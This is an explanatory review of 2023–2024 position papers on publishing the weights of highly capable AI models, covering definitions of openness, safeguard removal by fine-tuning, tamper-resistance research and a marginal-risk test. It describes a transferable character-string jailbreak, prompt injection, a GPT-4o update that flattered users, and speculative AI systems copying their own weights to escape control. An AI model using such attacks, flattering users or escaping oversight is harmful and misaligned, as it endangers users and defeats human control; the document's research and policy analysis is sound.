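# The 2023–2024 Position Papers on Open-Sourcing Highly Capable AI Models

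## The papers and what each meant by an open, highly capable model

The core of an AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is its weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them private and offer the model only as an online service. Between September 2023 and mid-2024, several groups of researchers published position papers on whether developers should publish the weights of very powerful models.

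Most of the argument is in three of these papers. The GovAI paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, September 2023), was led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. (A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks.) The paper argued that some models of the near future may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The Princeton-Stanford paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024), set out the benefits of open weights and found that existing research could not yet show how much risk they add. The Oxford paper, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, April 2024), made the case for publishing models responsibly in the near and medium term.

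### Weights, fine-tuning and APIs

Training a model costs far more than running one, so a person who downloads a trained model gets the result of the whole training run for very little money. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 70 billion weights (also called parameters). The finished file takes up about 129 gigabytes and fits on two specialised processors, which anyone could rent at the time for a total of about $4 an hour.

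To run a model, a user needs its weights, the architecture code that describes how the weights fit together, and inference code that passes a request through the model and returns the answer. The architecture usually comes with the weights, and a competent programmer can write the inference code or have a chatbot write it. Training code and training data matter to someone who wants to rebuild the model from scratch or find out why it behaves as it does, but a person can run and alter the model without them. The debate therefore focuses on the weights.

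Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own patient records without sending them to an outside company. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning was enough preparation to do it, though they added that experience helps when a training run goes wrong.

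Programmers who build on a closed model use an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. The developer can log, filter or limit those requests, or cut a user off. If an API offers fine-tuning, the developer can also inspect the examples a customer uploads. The developer loses all these controls once the weights are published. Kapoor and colleagues list five distinguishing properties of open models: more people can access them, users can customise them more freely, they run on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot monitor how people use them. They attribute both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties. All three papers accept that publication is irreversible.

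### From GPT-2 to Llama 2

The argument is older than the papers. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that propagandists would use the model to mass-produce disinformation, so it published the smallest version first and the largest only in November. This approach, called staged release, widens access step by step while the developer watches how people use the model. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the process. Stability AI tried something similar in August 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered as a service on its own computers, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

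Meta's LLaMA turned the open release of AI models from a specialist question into a political one. Meta offered the weights of this language model to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, in early March 2023, the weights were on the open internet. (The Oxford paper's tables date the original release to February 2023, the Princeton-Stanford history to March.) Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the model. Seger and colleagues concluded from the episode that leaks will be frequent, because the files are fairly small and people can pass them on without a trace.

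In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2. This time it published the weights itself, allowed commercial use, and called the model open source. But the licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from using its outputs to train another large language model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, called the label false and misleading. Within five months Meta had gone from vetting researchers one at a time to publishing its best language model, which naturally raised the question of what it would do with the next one. The GovAI paper came out two months after Llama 2.

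By the time the Princeton-Stanford paper appeared, governments were also considering open models. In late 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Negotiators of the European Union's AI Act had agreed to exempt open models from some of its obligations.

### The authors and their headline claims

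The GovAI paper has 22 authors, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge, Harvard Law School, the Canadian AI institute Mila and a number of policy institutes. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim. The paper drew attention for the claim in its abstract that the risks of publishing "some highly capable foundation models" likely to appear soon may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that, if so, developers should share the model by safer means. The paper also acknowledges in the abstract that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development.

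The Princeton-Stanford paper, by Kapoor and 24 colleagues, centers on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. They looked at seven ways of misusing models and found that past studies mostly failed to measure this risk. They did not conclude that open models are safe, and they found that the added risk from faked sexual images was already considerable.

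The Oxford paper has 24 authors, most of them from universities and the largest group from the University of Oxford. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. It is the most partisan of the three papers. Eiras and colleagues argue that companies with a commercial interest in closed models often exaggerate the dangers of open ones. They would still let developers choose whether to release their models openly, because forcing companies to publish would put investment at risk. A longer version followed in May 2024. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) extends the case for openness to much more powerful systems.

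The GovAI and Princeton-Stanford papers had some contributors in common, so the people involved do not divide neatly into two camps. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a collective that builds fully open language models, and Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub gave feedback on the GovAI paper and then co-wrote the Princeton-Stanford paper. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, also commented on the GovAI draft. Her colleague Yacine Jernite co-wrote the Princeton-Stanford paper, as did Joelle Pineau of Meta, Victor Storchan of Mozilla AI and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. The authors state that they do not speak for their employers, but several of those employers publish or distribute open models and stood to lose from restrictions.

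Eiras and colleagues misread the GovAI paper by Seger and colleagues when they cite it as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed. Seger and colleagues' proposal covers only some future models for some period, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim existing models are already too risky.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

The papers describe openness as a scale from closed to open, and they took that scale from one source, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, February 2023). That paper sorted the AI systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

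| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access as months pass | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
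| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Each level further down the table lets outside researchers do more and gives the developer less control. At most levels, the developer can also choose whether to give everyone access or to gate the model, admitting only selected people. Solaiman thought gating worked tolerably for hosted models, where the developer can revoke an account, but poorly for downloads, since researchers pass files to one another. LLaMA leaked within weeks after her paper appeared. She also found that language models had grown more closed since GPT-2. Those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while the more powerful ones, particularly from large companies, tended to be closed.

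Staged release fits badly among the six levels because it describes a schedule, while the other five describe an amount of access. GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended as a downloadable model, as Solaiman herself notes. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by treating change over time separately from who may use a model and for what.

Each group used the gradient differently. Seger and colleagues reproduce it and count its two most open levels, excluding gated downloads, as open source. They call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and base much of their case for alternatives on the levels in between. Kapoor and colleagues cite the gradient but deliberately use only two categories, a split they call "reductive, but useful". They argue that most of the disputed risks begin at a single point, when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights. Eiras and colleagues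 wanted more detail than the gradient offers, so they built their own scale.

### Three meanings of "open"

| | What must be available | Whether the licence matters | Which models the argument covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Architecture and weights, free, to anyone | No | Future models that often match or beat people across many cognitive tasks |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Weights, widely | No | Foundation models of any capability |
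| Eiras and colleagues | All components, each with its own grade | Yes | Models short of a dramatic technical advance |

Seger and colleagues knew that software developers use the term "open source" differently. An open-source software licence must meet ten criteria, including that it not discriminate against any group of users or field of use. Seger and colleagues set licences aside because they were interested in danger. A licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce once the model is in circulation, and it will not deter someone planning a serious crime.

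Kapoor and colleagues use nearly the same definition as GovAI. A developer has to release only the weights, and need not do so in stages. The weights must be widely available, but the developer may set restrictions such as a minimum age and limit what people use the model for. The two definitions differ only in borderline cases. Seger and colleagues treat a model that people must fill out a form to get, like the first LLaMA, as a gated download, so they don't consider it open until it leaks. Kapoor and colleagues are less strict, and they take LLaMA as proof that restrictions on users hardly work.

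In the Oxford paper, Eiras and colleagues use "open source" without qualification to cover every artefact that goes into a model: the code for each stage of training, the data for each stage, the evaluation code and test data, the inference code and the weights. They grade code from C1 to C5 and data, which includes the weights, from D1 to D5. The lowest grade means unavailable and the highest means free of restrictions. The grades in between depend on the licence, which earns one point for each of five permissions: to use the component for research, to use it for any commercial purpose, to modify it at will, to hold copyright in derivative work, and to put that derivative work under a different licence. Five points give C5 or D5, four give C4 or D4, and two or three give C3 or D3. With one point or none, code drops to C2 but data stays at D3, because D2 means access through a paid API. As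 a result, the weights of GPT-4, which nobody outside OpenAI could download, score D2 and count as "semi-open", whereas both other papers would call GPT-4 closed.

Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 40 language models released from 2019 to 2023, choosing them mainly for their user ratings, academic citations and downloads. They found a rough balance between open and closed for inference code and weights. A count of their entries shows that 23 of the 40 models had publicly available weights, 18 of them without restrictions. The components used to train the models were more closed. Pre-training code was available for 15 models. They graded the data used in training on human preferences for nine models, and only one of those datasets was public, the one for an early Anthropic model whose weights were not public.

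By a stricter count, only six of the 40 models get the top grade on every component that received a grade: GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia from EleutherAI, FairSeq Dense from Meta, and Cerebras-GPT. The largest has 20 billion parameters, and none went through the preference training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. So only a handful of small research models were open source in the full Oxford sense. Some of the benefits of open source that Eiras and colleagues list, such as letting outsiders check the training data for copyrighted or toxic material, apply to those models but not to the open-weight models that companies adopt.

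The definitions lead to different verdicts on Llama 2 from the same facts about its release. It is open under the GovAI definition, despite the 700-million-user clause, because anyone could get its architecture and weights free of charge. Kapoor and colleagues name it as an open model in their abstract. On Solaiman's gradient it is downloadable but not fully open. On the Oxford scale its licence earns three points, losing one on modification and one because derivative work must keep the same licence. The inference code therefore gets C3 and the weights D3, which makes both semi-open. The other eight graded components are fully closed: the code for all three training stages and the evaluation code get C1, and the data for those stages and the safety test data get D1. The Open Source Initiative did not consider Llama 2 open source.

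### What counts as highly capable

Seger and colleagues call a foundation model highly capable when it performs well on many kinds of mental tasks, often as well as a human or better. They do not say whether they mean an average adult or a specialist, which would be very different standards. They chose the phrase over the more common "frontier models" because the frontier moves, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid can still do so after a better model is released.

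They treat high capability as a warning sign of extreme risks, not as a worry in itself. By extreme risks they mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. For scale, they cite earlier work that describes tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In the section on definitions, Seger and colleagues call it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. In footnote 30, attached to their first recommendation, they write that they "do not make any predictions" about how risky the next generation will be. These statements are consistent if the first is a precaution. But the recommendation itself predicts, without giving a date, that some highly capable models *will* be too risky to publish at first. Together, these passages imply that such a model will come at some point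 and that developers should prepare as if it were the next one.

This makes the paper hard to prove wrong on its own terms. If the next generation of open models turned out harmless, Seger and colleagues could fairly reply that they had never said otherwise. The closest the paper comes to giving a date is when it cites Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had warned after tests with biosecurity experts that models might give real help to people misusing biology within two to three years. Counted from 2023, that period ends in 2026.

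Kapoor and colleagues set no capability threshold. Their examples of open foundation models range from BERT, a modest text model with no chat function, to Llama 2. They expect misuse to become easier as models improve, and they intend their method to be reapplied to each new generation. Their assessment covers the evidence available as of February 2024.

Eiras and colleagues divide the future into stages without giving dates. In the near term, people begin to use and experiment with existing technology. In the mid-term, adoption is widespread and developers scale up the same technology with predictable results. More resources bring more benefits and more risks, but "technological capabilities have not radically improved". Eiras and colleagues expect models in this stage to handle images as well as text and to act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. The long term begins with a technical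 advance that brings dramatically greater capabilities, perhaps a new paradigm or a far more efficient use of data. They place catastrophic dangers such as chemical warfare in this stage. The conference paper endorses open models only for the earlier stages.

### A model of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, is a good test of these categories. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), forty times as many as the largest Llama 2. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026 and had published the full weights by late November, when People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described it as the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. The same article explains that "open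 source" in AI mostly means open weights, so the looser definition has prevailed in everyday language.

The model is open by the definitions of both Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues. Its grade on the Oxford scale would depend on the terms of its licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists as the company's own rather than a standard one. People can download the model, but no home computer will run it. Stored at one byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights fill 2.8 terabytes, more than ten times the 256 gigabytes that Seger and colleagues gave in 2023 as the usual upper limit for such files. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, revised her account of release to reflect that a published model can be out of reach for people without the hardware, while a closed one with a simple interface reaches millions. Other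 companies can host Kimi's weights, however, and Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, says Moonshot probably published them partly to spread the model beyond its own overloaded computers.

K3.1 Pro fits the GovAI definition on almost any reading. At launch it scored 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. Willison noted that no other model with open weights, released or promised, had come so close to the best closed models. The index compares models with each other rather than with people, so it is only indirect evidence of human-level work. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the developer Moonshot AI, adds some evidence by describing an internal test in which the model built a simulator of human walking. The simulated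 figure at first collapsed within seconds. Over 167 rounds, the model diagnosed its own failures and refined the controller until the figure walked steadily for 11.2 seconds. Few people could do that, and the task comes from just one of the hundreds of fields in which Moonshot trained the model.

The GovAI definition does not settle whether K3.1 Pro is too risky to publish. Moonshot evidently considered the question, because it measured the model's ability to write working software exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before release, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

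K3.1 Pro still fits the Oxford paper's mid-term stage by its origins, but less clearly by its abilities. Moonshot AI presents it as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training, and reports that each addition of computing power brought stable, predictable gains, which is almost exactly how Eiras and colleagues define the stage. The model also reads images and works as an agent, as they expected of mid-term models. But the improvement from Llama 2 to a system that carries an engineering project through 167 rounds looks radical, and it required no break with existing technology. Eiras and colleagues assume that a dramatic rise in capability will come with a recognisable technical leap, so their stages don't account for one that comes from gradual scaling.

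In April 2024 a careful reader could have accepted all three headline claims: that publishing Llama 2 did more good than harm, that the research on added risk was thin, and that some later model might be too dangerous to release. The claims concerned different models at different times, which explained part of the disagreement. That explanation doesn't work for K3.1 Pro, which is highly capable in the GovAI sense and, by the letter of the definition, mid-term in the Oxford sense, so the arguments for caution and for publication both apply to it. It never worked for the longer Oxford version, in which Eiras and colleagues also support open release in the long-term stage, up to artificial general intelligence, because they think it would lower the risk of catastrophe by helping alignment research and keeping power in balance. However the terms are defined, this conflicts with the position of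 Seger and colleagues, who expected publication to do the most damage when models are most capable.

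## Why the GovAI paper expected open release to become more dangerous

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the same controls whether the model is weak or strong. Seger and colleagues expected this loss to matter more as models improve, because a stronger model can do more harm. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and train the model in harmful abilities it lacked at release. The developer cannot take the model back, and the model's flaws pass into whatever other people build on it. All of this was already true of Llama 2, but Seger and colleagues worried about the same problems in a model that could help someone build a weapon.

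### Removing safeguards and adding abilities

Developers usually protect a model with filters that check requests and answers, and with training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The filters are separate from the model, so people who run their own copy can leave them out. Fine-tuning can undo the refusal training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Elizabeth Seger, who led the GovAI paper, and Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the Princeton-Stanford paper, are among the review's co-authors.

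Seger and colleagues also concluded that one company's open release can expose weaknesses in its competitors' closed models. They pointed to a 2023 study in which researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a small open chatbot, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

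Seger and colleagues acknowledge that adding a harmful ability to a model is harder than removing a refusal, because it takes suitable training examples as well as computing power and skill. But the possibility undermines safety testing before release, because a model that could not do something dangerous when its developer tested it may be able to after someone else trains it further.

Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. Training the largest Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while Seger and colleagues put the cost of answering a 750-word prompt at 0.2 to 6 cents. The price of the training run could therefore cover between 28 million and 1.7 billion prompts. Some attacks would need only a few prompts, since a single critical vulnerability may be enough to disrupt a power grid. A propaganda campaign needs far more, but a million answers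 would have cost only $2,000 to $60,000.

Larger models cost more to run, but an organised group could still easily afford them. Llama 2 fit on two processors, and at one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 35 of the same kind. Renting 35 at the 2023 price of about $2 an hour each would cost about $70 an hour. Seger and colleagues also expected high training costs to offer only temporary protection. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000.

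### No recall, and no forced updates

All three groups accept that a developer cannot take back published weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that even if hosting sites stop distributing a model, existing copies keep working and users can pass them on directly.

OpenAI has since released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which now has more than three million downloads a month.

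Most people who build on an open model mean no harm, but they can still spread its flaws. They inherit its biases and weaknesses when they use it for tasks nobody tested it on, fine-tune it for a specialised job, or connect it to the internet and other programs. A common weakness is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Fine-tuning can also bring back a flaw the original developer had fixed.

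The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users of ordinary software benefit from updating because a patch protects them, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability they want. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. If the new version refuses to do this, they will want to keep the old one, and they may have reason not to report its flaws.

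### Five factors in the offence-defence balance

Publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Open-source programmers have long argued that when everyone can read the code, honest people find and fix security flaws first. To judge whether this applies to AI, Seger and colleagues use five factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a study of when publishing research helps people misuse a technology and when it helps prevent misuse.

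| Factor | Flaw in ordinary software | Flaw in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people have got the knowledge without publication? | Probably, since attackers can find software flaws themselves | Less likely, since the weights reveal weaknesses that are hard to find from outside |
| Capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge | Attackers and defenders both need programming skill | Running a finished model is cheap, and more people learn to fine-tune every year |
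| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defence? | Many outside programmers can check and repair the code | Outsiders can help, but the research is slow and expensive |
| Availability of effective solutions | A patch is fairly easy to write and usually closes the hole | Most fixes are partial |
| Difficulty and cost of spreading solutions | Automatic updates deliver the patch | Nobody can make users update, and some prefer the old version |

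Seger and colleagues do not apply the capacity factor to software, so the software entry in that row is an inference. They write most about why fixes for models are partial. Researchers often can't find the source of a fault because they don't understand how advanced models work internally. Bias comes from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely. Addressing some misuse requires changes in society rather than in the model. Other faults come from how language models work, since their answers are partly random and they can't reliably distinguish an injected instruction from an ordinary request.

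Two entries in the table are weaker than they look. Seger and colleagues say that software is easy to update automatically, but they also say that users of open-source software usually fail to install patches. The difference in how fixes spread is therefore smaller than they suggest, though the incentive to refuse a safety update remains. The other entry, counterfactual possession, changes over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Once one open model has a dangerous ability, a second with the same ability gives attackers little they didn't already have. This factor therefore counts most against the first open model to reach each new level, which is why the Princeton-Stanford paper considers marginal risk.

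Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model, the use and the combination of components released, and new defences may shift it. Shevlane and Dafoe are more cautious still. They write in their abstract that disclosing software flaws often favours defence and that this "cannot be assumed for AI research", but they do not say there that AI research favours attackers.

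Seger and colleagues firmly hold that open AI favours offence more than open software does. This could be true even if open models were no more dangerous than closed ones, because it compares AI with software. Deciding whether to release a model requires comparing open models with closed ones, and the Oxford paper focuses its objections on that comparison.

### The Oxford paper's four replies

In their conference paper, Eiras and colleagues dispute four common claims about closed models, the first being that these models have stronger safeguards. They grant that several studies found closed models safer, but point out that users have bypassed the safeguards by disguising or translating their requests, and by fine-tuning the models through official services. They doubt that any developer can fully prevent such attacks. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a closed release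 is safer without checking how well its defences work.

This reply does weaken the case for closed models. Seger and colleagues cite the 2023 character-string attack as a harm that open weights caused, while Eiras and colleagues cite it as proof that closed models are vulnerable, and both are right. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak by blocking the method or closing the account, whereas a downloaded model will keep working after someone strips its safeguards.

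Eiras and colleagues also deny that developers can always cut off access to a closed model. Thieves may steal the weights, and some customers run closed models on their own premises. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of the company's models, which had 70 billion parameters. But a leak is a problem because the developer cannot reverse it, so this objection presupposes that publication is irreversible. Keeping weights private carries some risk of losing control of them, whereas publishing them makes that loss certain.

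Third, Eiras and colleagues dispute the claim that governments can make closed developers safer through regulation. They note that some companies have released closed models with poor safeguards or none, and that criminals can build and sell their own, so regulation may mostly raise costs for law-abiding users. This is a fair objection to assuming that closed models are supervised. It is weaker against the alternative Seger and colleagues have in mind, a company that monitors its API carefully.

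The last reply is that internet providers, cloud companies, social media platforms and the police also have chances to prevent harm, besides the model's provider. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon still has to obtain the chemicals and equipment, and might have found the same instructions on the web. In the longer version, Eiras and colleagues separate "material" threats, which need controlled goods and laboratories, from "informational" ones such as fraud and disinformation. They argue that harm is limited by the capacity to act on information, and that this capacity is the same whether the model is open or closed.

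This is the best of the four replies because it applies even after an irreversible release. If other barriers hold, a public model without safeguards may do little damage. This reply works best for threats that depend on scarce materials, and less well when the model's output is itself harmful, such as a fake sexual image, because there is no later purchase or delivery to stop.

None of the four replies shows that a developer can recall published weights. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this inability as a drawback of open models and recommend careful release policies. In the longer version, they suggest that the problem fades with time, because attackers will lose interest in old open models as better, closely monitored closed ones appear. This is hard to reconcile with their first reply. If the monitoring works, attackers have good reason to stay with the old model, which will do what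 they ask, and if they can easily evade the monitoring, the newer models are not so safe. An old model also keeps any dangerous abilities it has after a better one comes out.

### Attempts to make open weights resist tampering

The argument would be weaker if developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method could reliably produce such safeguards, while Eiras and colleagues expected in 2024 that open safeguards would improve. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, most of which try to make a finished model harder to retrain.

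Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, since tampering can leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to be useful. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful, which shows that none of the defences reliably preserved the model's refusals. The score does not measure how much the answers would help a criminal, because a convincing answer can still be wrong.

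Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), but even the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology with possible weapons uses from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the Princeton-Stanford paper, had the original idea. The strictest filter used a keyword list and removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents.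 Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues asked the models about harmless topics close to weapons-related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, while earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

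The filtered models could still answer questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An additional defence blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can find the right text could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much less useful a model is if it has to look information up with a search tool instead of having learned it in training.

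Ten thousand steps is also not very many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Their research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The experiment also used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, so it can't show how well filtering would work on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

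Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it works for whole fields of science but not for narrower topics, or for tendencies such as producing toxic text. A biology filter, for example, can remove specialist literature and leave a useful model. The researchers leave open whether filtering could remove the ability to attack computer systems, because defenders use much of the same knowledge. A filter for hacking might also make the model worse at finding and fixing security holes.

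Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training against tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The others may have done more than they published.

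The research improves the prospects for open release but does not refute the GovAI argument. Data filtering can make a harmful ability harder to restore, which is an advance on 2023. Casper and colleagues still hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only make undoing it more laborious. Developers also have to get the filter right before release, since they cannot withdraw a faulty version afterwards.

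### Loss of control

Apart from human misuse, another worry is that a very capable AI system might escape human control. Seger and colleagues mention systems that could acquire money and computing power without permission or copy their own weights elsewhere, but they call these abilities "more speculative" than help with weapons and base little of their case on them. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues exclude AI takeover scenarios from their analysis, so their finding that the evidence of added risk was thin does not cover loss of control.

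Only the longer Oxford paper discusses the subject at length. In it, Eiras and colleagues consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs very well on a wide range of mental tasks. They stress that any discussion of its risks is highly speculative. Their argument depends on whether developers achieve what they call technical alignment, meaning that a system behaves as its creators and providers intend.

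They first suppose that AGI arrives before technical alignment. In that case, they think it would hardly matter whether the weights were open, because nobody could contain an uncontrollable system. But they argue that openness could make this outcome less likely. More researchers could work on alignment, problems in open models would give early warning, and the public could use open AGI to monitor closed systems.

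The first two benefits come from studying models built before AGI, so they are reasons to publish those models, but not AGI itself. Early warning also requires the open models to be advanced enough to show the problems that matter. Using open AGI as a monitor assumes that the monitor is under control, which contradicts the premise that alignment has failed.

Eiras and colleagues then suppose that technical alignment succeeds. In that case, they argue, the main danger would be the company or government that controls a closed AGI, and they cite accusations that tobacco and oil companies put profit before public welfare. If the weights were open, regulators, consumers and companies could each use AGI to protect their interests and keep the others in check. They also hope that open AGI could help societies settle conflicts and act together on problems such as climate change, and call this the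 only path with the potential to guarantee safety.

This balance depends on defence being at least roughly as easy as attack. If a small group could use AGI to cause a disaster that everyone else's AGI could not prevent, equal access would not protect anyone. Eiras and colleagues welcome the prospect of different people aligning an open AGI with their own interests, but those people would include the attackers Seger and colleagues had in mind when they warned that anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

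## The six-step test for marginal risk

One of Seger and colleagues' five factors was whether attackers would have gained an ability without publication. Kapoor and colleagues built their whole risk analysis around that question. They adapted their six-step test for marginal risk from threat modelling, the practice by which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system, how, and what stands in the way. An analyst applies all six steps to one kind of misuse at a time.

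### The steps

Targeted phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person to trick them out of money or a password, makes a convenient example.

1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, how the attacker would carry it out, and what kind of attacker it would be, since a lone hacker has different methods and resources from a government agency. The result is a claim specific enough to check, for example that criminals with little skill will have a language model write convincing personal emails to thousands of people.
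2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models, so the analyst needs to know how common and how harmful the practice already is. This gives the level from which to measure any increase.
3. Describe the existing defences. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. This step shows how much of a new attack the current protections would stop.
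4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst now compares what attackers can do with an open model to what they could do before. The model may only repeat what is on Wikipedia. It may produce attacks that current defences already handle, as when email filters catch phishing messages regardless of who or what wrote them. Or it may make something new possible, or produce so much harmful material that the police cannot keep up.
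5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders adapt, and open models can help them, for instance by detecting disinformation or finding bugs in software. This step yields a forecast of how much of the added risk will last.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The conclusion may depend on how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run, or how quickly attackers change their methods. Writing this down lets a critic see which assumption to dispute, and tells the analyst when to repeat the exercise.

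Kapoor and colleagues give no formula for combining the steps and do not say how much marginal risk is too much. Two careful analysts could therefore complete all six steps and still disagree about a release, though they would know which step they disagreed on.

### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that researchers had linked to open models. The studies covered phishing (Hazell), cyberattacks (Seger and colleagues), disinformation (Musser), biological weapons (Gopal and colleagues), voice cloning (Ovadya and Whittlestone), faked sexual images (Lakatos) and child sexual abuse material (Thiel and colleagues). Kapoor and colleagues gave each study a full mark, a partial mark or none for each step.

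| Study's subject | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
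| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Faked sexual images | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

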